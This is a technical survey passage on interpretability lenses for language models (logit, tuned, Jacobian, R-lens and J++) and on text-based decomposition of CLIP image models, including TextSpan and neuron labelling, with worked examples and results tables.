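The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and the vector b shifts it. Together they form an affine map, with a separate one for each layer. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A and b to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the actual next word, training doesn't push it to learn things about language that the model hasn't learned.

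Training starts from the identity, which is the plain logit lens, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own at every depth, in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and most of the bias towards particular words disappeared. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with no significant loss on a set of chat conversations. Someone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may therefore not need to train a second lens.

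The tuned lens has a drawback for labelling because it is trained to match the model's final output. In the sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the stream contains "spider" at some layer before the model answers "8". At that layer, the lens gets a lower loss by returning "8" than by returning "spider". It can use anything in the stream that correlates with the final answer, even if the later layers haven't yet computed that answer. Better training should therefore make the intermediate step less visible.

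*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. They found it less useful than even the logit lens for studying internal computation. That is a fair objection to using the tuned lens for claims about what an activation contains, but it is still a good tool for its original purpose, following how the model's next-token prediction develops. Belrose and colleagues also showed that the directions with the most influence on the lens tend to have a large influence on the model, so the lens isn't picking up irrelevant information.

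### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gets its matrix from the network's derivatives instead of by training. It involves four steps.

The first step is to calculate, for one position in one text, how the final vector would change if the vector at layer ℓ changed slightly. The result is a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. In the toy example, raising the first number of the layer-ℓ vector by 0.01 raises the second number of the final vector by 0.01, and raising the second number of the layer-ℓ vector by 0.01 lowers the first number of the final vector by 0.01. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter turn.

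The second step is to do the same for the final vectors at all later positions, because attention can carry the effect of a change at one word to the model's predictions many words later.

Third, average all these Jacobians:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts that resembled the model's pretraining text. A single text's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to that text. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency.

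Fourth, read the vector through the averaged matrix:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ · h))

The J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity. Each row of W_U · J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token, the direction at layer ℓ that favours that token. In the toy example, the J-lens vector of "Paris" is (0, −2). A neuron that writes (0, −1) would get the label "Paris", although a direct projection gives "Paris" a score of zero.

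Since J_ℓ is a fixed matrix, the J-lens also works for single components. One multiplies a head's output, a neuron's output vector or a feature's decoder vector by the matrix for its layer, then continues as before. If the divisor in the normalisation is held fixed, the components' scores still add up to the lens's score for the whole stream, whereas in direct logit attribution they add up to the model's actual logits.

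A Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change, but the readout in the last step multiplies it by the entire vector. The Jacobian is also an average over many texts, so it may not suit the text at hand. The J-lens therefore estimates what a vector tends to make the model output, now or later, and can be wrong about any particular case.

Most of the computation goes into the derivatives. A backward pass, which training uses to trace an output back through the network, gives the derivatives of one number in the final vector with respect to all layers and positions at once. A model whose vectors have 5,000 numbers therefore needs 5,000 backward passes per prompt. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, reports that 10 prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well. That would take 50,000 passes on short texts, which the reviewer considers feasible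 even for frontier models. Once the matrix has been computed, each readout takes one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens.

### What appears at which depth

The J-lens is easier to read at some layers than at others. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The lists from later layers contain recognisable concepts, until the last few layers, where they switch to the token the model is about to produce.

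One experiment shows this sequence at a single position. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They read the stream at "ook", the middle of "crookedly". Intermediate layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", and "orange" was the top token across a range of layers. In the final layers the list changed to "edly", the rest of the word. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lists went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the next token.

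A J-lens label therefore needs to include the layer it came from. "Nine" and "seven" both correctly describe the content at the same position, but at different layers, and neither appears in the last layers.

The logit lens and the J-lens agree closely in the last several layers. They diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens still returns sensible words at depths where the logit lens no longer does. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless call the logit lens quite useful in practice. It finds much of the same content, but less reliably.

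### J-space

A ranked list tends to contain near-duplicates, because related tokens have similar vectors. An alternative is to rebuild the activation from a few J-lens vectors. In the toy example, the J-lens vectors are (0, −2) for "Paris", (1, −1) for "Rome", (2, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "cat". The neuron's vector can then be written as

(1, 0.5) = 0.5 × "the" + 0.5 × "cat"

"Rome" and "cat" tie for second in the ranked list, each with a score of 0.5. But "Rome" gets its score only because its vector partly overlaps with the vector for "the", so it does not appear in the sum.

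J-space is the set of all vectors that can be written as sums of J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients and only a small number of tokens, usually no more than 25. Without the limit on tokens, these sums could represent almost any vector, because there are more tokens than coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues chose 25 because they saw about that many J-lens vectors meaningfully active at one time, and they describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

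An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to it, and the rest of the activation lies outside J-space. If the toy example allowed only one token, the component would be 0.5 × "the", or (1, 0), and (0, 0.5) would be left over. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component typically accounts for a small part of the activation's variance, and never more than 10%.

This limits what J-lens labels can cover, since at least nine tenths of the variance is in directions that no short list of tokens describes. The J-space part, though small, seems to matter more than its size suggests, at least for what the model can report. When the researchers swapped one concept for another, the J-space components brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while the much larger remainders did so in only 5%. But the parsing, bookkeeping and attention-steering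 that make up the rest of the computation mostly don't appear in a J-lens list.

### Where the improvement comes from

Undoing the change of coordinates seems to explain only part of the J-lens's advantage. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that, in the original paper's tests, versions of the J-lens that count effects at just one position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain came from including effects on later tokens.

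The review illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research on how models recall facts found that they retrieve facts about Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago", at the word "Jordan". Neither is likely to be the next word. A lens that considers only the next token is therefore unlikely to rank "basketball" highly there. A lens that covers later tokens is more likely to, because the model may well say "basketball" a few words later.

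The single-position versions may be better than their scores. Gurnee and colleagues found their lists clearer than those of the logit lens in the late-middle layers, and the reviewer suspects the tests don't measure this difference. Intermediate concepts are often still present in late layers, where the logit lens can find them too.

The review argues, in essence, that derivatives work better than a map trained by regression because regression picks up what the later layers go on to compute, while the Jacobian picks up what is already there. Suppose a middle layer has a number for "France", which is either 0 or 2, and the later layers add 3 to the score for "Paris" whenever that number exceeds 1. A line fitted to this data rises by 1.5 in "Paris" for each unit of "France", so a fitted lens would list "Paris" at the middle layer, before the model has computed it. The J-lens would leave "Paris"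 out, because the derivative is zero at both 0 and 2, where a tiny change doesn't cross the threshold.

But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives that if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian exactly equals the slope of the best linear fit to the average future final-layer vector. In the example, a bell-shaped spread of "France" values would put some texts right at the threshold, where a tiny change has an enormous effect. These few texts would raise the average derivative to the fitted slope, and "Paris" would be back on the list.

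So the review's argument works only to the extent that real activations aren't Gaussian. Yan and colleagues treat the resulting difference between the two slopes as an error in the J-lens, but according to the review it makes the lens useful. Neither view seems entirely right. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the difference grows towards the early layers, where J-lens lists are worst. Some departure from the best fit may keep the lens from skipping ahead, but a large one just makes it inaccurate. Part of the difference in behaviour between the tuned lens and the J-lens probably also comes from their targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the next token.

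### Which positions matter

The average in J_ℓ gives every pair of positions the same weight, but Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of pairs dominates it. They measured each pair by the squared size of its Jacobian. The pairs with large Jacobians were of two kinds. In some, which the paper calls short horizons, the two positions were the same or close together. In the others, which it calls sparse concepts, one position influenced many later ones or was influenced by many earlier ones.

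They then built J-lenses for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs only, using the same 200 examples for each lens. They ran the lenses on six tasks with a known intermediate concept. The score is the number of layer and position combinations in a prompt where the concept was among the top ten tokens. "Multihop" is the task most like the spider example, in which the model needs an unstated fact to reach the answer.

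| Jacobians in the average | Mean of six tasks | Multihop |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping the largest fifth of the pairs raised the average by 18%. Most of the gain came from tasks on translation, arithmetic order and misspelt words, while the multihop score fell slightly. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. This kind of count also gives a higher score to a lens that returns the same concept at many layers, which may not help someone who needs to see it only once.

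The last two rows show how much later tokens matter. A lens that ignores them keeps about nine tenths of the score on average. On multihop questions it loses a fifth, while a lens that uses *only* later tokens loses nothing. Later tokens therefore appear to matter most for unstated intermediate facts, the kind of content an auditor would most want to find.

### Cleaner derivatives

The J-lens's output is noisy in early layers. Those layers may contain nothing expressible in words, or the lens may fail to detect what is there. The second explanation is plausible because derivatives accumulate errors as they pass backwards through dozens of layers.

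The R-lens, a variant from later in 2026, tests it by changing how the backward pass handles the non-linear parts of the network. Everything else stays the same. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output, and there are three of them:

- The divisor in each normalisation counts as a constant.
- In a neuron's activation function, the factor that bends the curve also counts as a constant, which leaves a simple multiplication.
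- Where a neuron multiplies two numbers, each gets half the credit for the product. Ordinary derivatives credit both in full and so count the product twice.

The R-lens's developers compared how well it and the J-lens find hidden concepts, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet. The R-lens did no better in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In the Michael Jordan sentence, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. Removing the R-lens directions for a concept also usually lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the J-lens ones. This suggests that the words the R-lens finds in early layers are more than artefacts of a smoother calculation, and that some of the J-lens's noise in those layers comes from the lens itself rather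 than the model.

In most cases the J-lens finds the same concept as the R-lens, but at a later layer. The R-lens is mainly an improvement for finding where in the network a concept first appears.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace much of the remaining noise to text positions whose derivatives corrupt the average. To build their J++ lens, they sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens at the end. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes.

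Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it surfaces intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, though they present the work as preliminary. Learning its weights requires a measure of list quality, which the plain J-lens doesn't need, so it may do best on the kind of concept that this measure rewards. Its filtering also makes lists look cleaner whether or not the remaining words are right.

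None of these changes helps with concepts that aren't single tokens. Many models split numbers into digits, so a model that has worked out "twenty-two" halfway through a calculation may have no token for it. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions of the J-lens for words and phrases of several tokens. But single tokens can be surprisingly expressive. When the reviewer's group repeated the main experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, they found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" that became active on ambiguous sentences. Preliminary tests suggested that these tokens also affected how the model processed the sentence, in which case the right label for such a direction would be an operation rather than a topic.

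### Reading neurons through the J-lens

The view that neurons mix unrelated concepts is based mostly on the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead use the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

The leading example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. From its inputs alone, it looks like a neuron with two unrelated meanings, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

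The sign matters here too, because this neuron has an effect only when its activation is negative, and it then adds the reverse of its output vector. Projecting the vector itself and reading the top of the list would have missed "John" with any lens. The choice of lens probably mattered less, because the neuron is in layer 28 of 32, where the logit lens and J-lens tend to agree.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports using vocabulary labels, though the figure probably depends on the lens, because a neuron that wrote "John" plus something no token expresses might be counted as having one meaning.

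Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* without relying on vocabulary readouts. They traced how neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B interact with other neurons and found that most have either a single role or one role that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Neither this method nor vocabulary readouts show that every neuron has a simple label.

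Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This seems to conflict with the idea that each layer needs its own correction. Both could be true if single directions stay fairly stable while the mixture of directions in the stream changes with depth. The overall statistics that Belrose and colleagues measured would then drift even if the direction for "John" stayed the same. This would also help explain why their trained maps worked on neighbouring layers, and why the uncorrected logit lens works as often as it does.

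A readout can also help select neurons for a task. In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their J-lens lists, most activating texts and automated descriptions, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

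### Choosing a lens

The number of variants is growing quickly. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) explains a family of them and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing lenses of the J-lens type. Such comparisons depend heavily on the task. A lens that best predicts the model's next token will do badly at finding unspoken steps, and vice versa.

The logit lens with a fixed normalisation is still the right way to calculate a component's direct effect, because correcting for later layers would add indirect effects. The J-lens is a better default for studying intermediate content in large recent models, and comparing its list with the logit lens's takes almost no extra work. An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed, so this recommendation doesn't extend to small, older models.

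| Lens | Models | Layers | Cost of fitting | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Works on GPT-2; poor on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT | Late | None | Direct effects; a first look |
| Tuned lens | Tested up to 20 billion parameters; carried over from LLaMA to its chat version Vicuna | All | Training on about 65 million tokens | Following how the next-token prediction forms |
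| J-lens | Large recent models; no advantage found on GPT-2 | From about a third of the way up to the last few | One backward pass per coordinate per prompt, for 10 to 1,000 prompts | Unspoken intermediate concepts |
| R-lens | Larger models; no gain in the smallest | Early layers as well | About the same as the J-lens | Finding where a concept first appears |
| J++ lens | Models with a published lens, or where one can afford to fit it | One matrix for every layer | R-lens plus clustering and learned weights | Intermediate concepts, when J-lens lists are too noisy |

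## Labelling parts of an image model with text

CLIP's image network has no unembedding matrix, but its last step does a similar job. It multiplies the final vector by a projection matrix, P, to map it into the joint embedding space, where sentences also have positions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) applies P to the contribution of one part of the network at a time and looks for sentences that describe it.

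### Splitting the image vector

The network cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and only the class token's final value goes into the output. Every layer adds to it, so the output is a sum:

image vector = P · initial class token + (P · attention output, summed over layers) + (P · feed-forward output, summed over layers)

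The attention term splits further, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. One patch contributes this much through one head:

contribution = attention to the patch × P · W_VO · patch vector

Adding these terms over all patches gives the head's contribution, and adding them over all heads and layers gives the patch's contribution. Both lie in the joint space, so each contribution's dot product with a sentence's vector shows how much it raises or lowers the image's match with that sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues handle normalisation as in direct logit attribution, except that they split the constant, which belongs to no component, equally among the terms.

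By a late layer, a patch's vector also contains information from other patches. A patch's contribution therefore shows where the head read the information, which may not be where that information appears in the picture.

To find out which parts of CLIP matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced parts' contributions with their averages over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured how often CLIP still matched an image to the right class name. Replacing all the feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L-14, the version they studied most closely, and by about three points in the smaller ViT-B-16. Replacing every attention layer except the last four made little difference, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. They therefore labelled only the 64 heads in those four layers. The experiment measured only direct effects,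 so earlier layers may still strongly affect the late heads' inputs.

### TextSpan

TextSpan, the labelling algorithm in the same paper, looks for a few sentences that account for most of the variation in a head's output:

1. Run many images through the model and record what the head contributes to each.
2. Compute the CLIP vectors of a large pool of sentences and project them onto the space that the head's outputs span.
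3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every output, and choose the sentence whose scores vary most across the images.
4. Subtract that sentence's direction from all the outputs and all the other sentences.
5. Go back to step 3 until there are enough sentences.

This method resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that every direction must correspond to a sentence from the pool. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) links the method to matching pursuit, an older family of signal-processing algorithms that rebuild a signal from a fixed dictionary.

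Suppose a head's outputs on three images, minus their average, are (3, 0), (−3, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool contains three texts.

| Text | Vector | Scores on the three images | Sum of squares | Vector after removing "beach" | New sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 0 | 18 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| coast | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.4, −1.8, −0.6 | 9.36 | (0, 0.6) | 0.72 |
| night | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −1 | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

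"Beach" scores highest in the first round. Removing its direction leaves outputs of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and little of the direction for "coast", so "night" scores highest in the second round. The label would be "beach, night", although "coast" had the second-highest score in the first round.

The result depends on a detail of normalisation. For an output c and a chosen sentence r, the removal step is

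c ← c − (c · r / |r|²) × r

and the same formula applies to the remaining sentences. Dividing by |r|² makes the subtraction exact, but the algorithm never rescales what is left of a sentence to its original length. If it did, "coast" would become (0, 1) and tie with "night". Leaving the vectors short seems right, because otherwise a near-synonym could return at full strength on the basis of a tiny remainder. For the same reason, a sentence that lies mostly outside the head's space starts with a short vector and rarely wins.

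TextSpan picks each later sentence for the part of its vector that remains after the directions of earlier picks are removed, but the list shows the whole sentence. If "night" had not been in the pool, "coast" would have been picked second for the part of its vector unrelated to beaches. The choice also ignores sign, because a head that writes strongly away from "beach" on some images also gives "beach" a high variance.

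### What the heads describe

Many of the lists have an obvious theme. The table gives some of the top five sentences for five heads of ViT-L-14.

| Head | Sentences | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10" | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geographic location |
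| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter D" | Letters |
| Layer 20, head 0 | "Picture taken in Hungary", "Playful siblings" | Unclear |

Even the clear labels leave some doubt. The counting head's list mixes numbers of objects with images of numerals, which are different things to detect. When Gandelsman and colleagues used this head to find images similar to one with two objects, the search returned other images with two objects, so the head does seem to count. They also retrieved the images whose head outputs best matched each head's top sentence. The images generally fitted, but this check isn't independent of the method because it scores labels in CLIP's own space.

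Not every head has a clear role. The paper offers three possible explanations: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right sentence, or the head may have a role only in combination with others. A TextSpan list alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

To test the labels overall, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that its sentences could express and replaced everything else in the network's output with averages. With 60 sentences per head, ViT-L-14 still reached 72.77%. This is limited evidence for the labels, because each head in this model can write in only about 64 independent directions. TextSpan projects the sentences into that space first, so 60 of them cover nearly all of it regardless of their meaning. The sentences also did better than common words or random vectors at every size tested, starting from 10 per head, which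 is more informative.

A more practical test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a land bird in front of water for a water bird. Gandelsman and colleagues picked the heads whose lists were about locations and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

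| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels were useful in all three models, since removing the labelled heads worked better than removing even the best random choice of heads. But random removal achieved 10 of the 25 points gained in ViT-L-14 and more than half the gain in ViT-B-16, so only the rest can be attributed to the labels. In ViT-H-14, removing the labelled heads also reduced accuracy on water birds in front of water from 69.8% to 62.3%.

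The split by patches can be used to locate objects. Scoring each patch's contribution against an object's name produces a heatmap, and applying a threshold turns the heatmap into an outline. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested. The average overlap with the true outlines (mean intersection over union) was 54.5%, compared with 47.5%. These results support the decomposition but provide little evidence about TextSpan's labels, because the heatmaps use the object's name rather than any sentence TextSpan chose.

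Looking at patches and heads together gives a closer check on individual labels. On a picture of Paris, a head with a location label wrote most strongly towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible showed the Eiffel Tower.

### Labelling neurons

The same approach fails for neurons, because the feed-forward blocks' direct contributions are almost the same for every image. Removing a neuron and measuring the total change isn't much better, because other neurons often compensate. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead followed a neuron's output through the later attention heads and from there straight to the output. They call this the second-order effect:

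second-order effect = sum over later heads and patches of (activation × attention to the patch) × (P · W_VO · w)

Here w is the neuron's output vector. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second is a fixed vector in the joint space for each later head. The formula corrects for the layers in between, as the Jacobian lens does for language models, but it counts only one kind of route from the neuron to the output and leaves out the neuron's influence on where later heads attend.

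In ViT-B-32, a 12-layer CLIP model, a neuron's second-order effect was large for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the full effect with a single direction, scaled for each image, hardly changed accuracy. In layer 9, the effect's main direction explained 48% of its variance on average, compared with 11% for the change measured by removing the neuron.

To label a neuron, the researchers rebuilt its direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors using orthogonal matching pursuit, a relative of TextSpan that works on a single vector. One neuron got "snowy" and "frost" from a pool of common words, and "Picture with falling snowflakes" from a pool of sentences. Another got "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images where it had the largest effects included both boats and cars. The labels usually show only the first few texts, and four texts are a very partial description of a neuron.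 It took about 128 texts per neuron to bring the model's accuracy close to the original.

Gandelsman and colleagues then used the labels to fool CLIP. They looked for neurons that push it from one class towards another, collected words from those neurons' labels, and had an image generator combine these words with the correct object. CLIP classified about 23 of 100 generated pictures of dogs as deer. It misclassified fewer than one in 100 when the words came from randomly chosen neurons, and about three in 100 when they were chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two classes. In the other four tasks, the labels' words fooled CLIP 5% to 8% of the time. These success rates are modest, but they are good evidence for the labels, because the labels were used to predict what would mislead CLIP in new pictures.

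Some CLIP models use a ResNet, an older type of image network, instead of a transformer. Each ResNet layer ends in a non-linear step, so the output isn't a sum over layers. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) therefore split only the last stage, where attention heads combine the outputs of the final neurons. They treated each neuron-head pair as a separate component.

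Pairs were simpler to describe than neurons. Describing each pair by one direction left accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, while describing each neuron by one direction lowered it to 66.9%. Replacing the least important 80% of pairs with averages reduced accuracy by only about 5%.

The text labels did not always reflect this finer division. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, and one of its pairs responded mostly to butterflies on clothing. The pair's strongest words were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", and nothing in its label referred to clothes. The pair's direction was also much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Bu and Gandelsman found the more specific role by looking at images, which suggests that a correct text label can still be too broad.

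Incomplete labels can still be useful. Bu and Gandelsman picked the five pairs closest to "yellow" and the five closest to "convertible", and tracked how much they contributed on photographs of cars from different years. These contributions followed the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles fairly well, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.71.

### Image models trained without text

Most image models have no joint space with text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to five such models by learning a linear map from each component's contribution into CLIP's space. The maps are trained so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector pointing the same way as CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a component's strong features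 stay strong after mapping.

The learned maps can be checked on one of the models, DeiT, which was trained to classify images into 1,000 ImageNet classes and has its own vector for each class. Running TextSpan on these vectors gives each component a reference list of ten class names without using CLIP. Lists made through the learned maps matched only 18.5% of the reference names on average, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with a single map shared by all components.

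Chance would give about 1%, so the maps preserve some information. For one component, the reference list was mostly furniture and rooms, such as "wardrobe", "desk" and "library". The mapped list included "filing cabinet", "bathtub" and "bookstore", but also "red wolf" and "snorkel". A reader might guess the general theme, but the individual names aren't reliable. The mixed lists aren't surprising, because the maps only have to give the right total, which can be divided among the components in many ways.

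Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many components share the same feature and that one component often responds to several, so they scored every component for every feature, such as colour or location, instead of giving each component one label. On Waterbirds, they removed the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds. Accuracy on the worst group rose in all six models they tested, from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, a model trained without labels. The experiment has no random baseline. Such a baseline accounted for much of the gain in CLIP, so these figures probably overstate how much the scores contributed.

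### Choices that shape the labels

TextSpan can only return texts from its pool. ChatGPT wrote general image descriptions for the original pool. The researchers noticed patterns in the first results, such as colours and letters, and asked ChatGPT for more sentences of those kinds, which produced a pool of 3,498 sentences. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it also makes some heads look more specialised than they would with the first pool. A head's top five labels can all be about letters only if the pool has at least five sentences about letters.

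The quality of a sentence has little effect on whether TextSpan selects it. The top result for one head was "Intrica wood carvingte", a garbled string in the candidate pool. CLIP gives every string a vector, and TextSpan cannot reject every candidate.

Labels drawn from pools of single words are harder to interpret. When Bu and Gandelsman ran TextSpan on ResNet heads with common English words, one head got "salford", "jcpenney" and "chattanooga". The head may respond to storefronts or street scenes, or the words' embeddings may happen to lie in the right direction. For neurons in ViT-B-32, full descriptions gave better accuracy than single words when each neuron had few texts, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew. When Gandelsman and colleagues gave TextSpan a pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes, it needed fewer sentences per head for the same accuracy,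 but at 60 per head the two pools did about equally well.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many texts a label should have. Enough texts can rebuild almost any vector, whether or not they describe it, and people read only the few at the top of the list. A reasonable check is to run the algorithm with two different pools of texts and see whether the top few still suggest the same role.

TextSpan's results also depend on the images used, because it can only find variation that occurs in them. A head that responds to handwriting would look inactive if none of the images contained handwriting. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) avoids this limitation by applying singular value decomposition to each head's W_VO matrix, which requires no images. As with language models, the result doesn't show how often the head uses each direction.

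Which layers to label depends on the model. Labelling only the last four is reasonable for CLIP, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet spread useful features over many more layers. The accuracy of these models fell to zero only after more than half of their layers were removed. Even in CLIP, labelling only late layers may miss something. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads in a 12-layer CLIP model trained on Chinese captions, one at a time. The five heads whose suppression most improved image search were all in the last three layers, but the researchers searched the whole network for larger groups of heads.

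A gap between image and text vectors further complicates labelling. The two form separate clusters, even though CLIP's training pulls matching pairs together. *Cross the Gap* (2025) attributes this to the training objective, and says the gap grows as the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the model separates right from wrong pairs, falls. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports a distance between the clusters' centres of 0.77 to 0.86 in four CLIP models and about 1.13 in two models of the related SigLIP family.

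TextSpan partly avoids this problem because it looks at how scores vary across images, which removes anything that all the images share. Directly comparing one head's output with a list of sentences doesn't remove that shared part. Moving the vectors can reduce the gap, and *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that a learned map on the text side did so on three of four datasets. But *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several findings that a smaller gap doesn't always improve performance, so it may not improve labels either.

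A related weakness affects TextSpan. Training compares images with texts but never texts with each other, so two sentences that match an image equally well can be far apart in the embedding space. Removing "beach" may therefore leave much of a paraphrase behind, and TextSpan can then list the paraphrase as if it were a separate aspect of the head.

Researchers can also look for a head's role without a pool of texts. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, searched for the heads that make CLIP read writing in images. Reading this writing can cause CLIP to classify a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is printed over it. They trained a small sparse network on each head's output and looked at which images activated each of its units. In heads that read text, these images tended to look quite different from each other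 apart from containing similar writing. They also scored how much a unit depended on patches where they had inserted text.

Shifting these heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 46.9%, and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. This supports the earlier TextSpan finding that some late heads specialise in letters. However, researchers must already have a role in mind to find it with this method, whereas TextSpan can suggest one.

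### Grading heads by consistency

TextSpan returns a list of sentences for each head, but someone still has to decide whether they share a theme. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) measures this with a Concept Consistency Score. ChatGPT first labels each head based on its top five sentences, using five hand-labelled heads as examples. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then each judge whether each sentence fits the label. The score is the number of sentences, from 0 to 5, that all three models agree fit the label.

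Across six CLIP models, 17% to 33% of the heads in the last four layers scored 5. The judges agreed well with a human reader on 100 sentences (kappa above 0.8), though the reader was one of the paper's authors.

The score measures how well the sentences fit the label, not how informative the label is. In the paper's own list, labels of heads with a perfect score include "Descriptions", "Visual" and "Subjects", which would fit almost any sentence in the pool. Another reason for caution is that human judges gave lower figures in an earlier study, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024). They judged how many heads had at least three sentences that fitted their label. For one small model the share was 14.5%, compared with about 63% based on the 2025 paper's scores. For one of the larger models, a ViT-L-14, the shares were 56% and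 84%. Both studies used TextSpan and ChatGPT labels on the same layers, so either the newer labels were broader or the automatic judges were more lenient.

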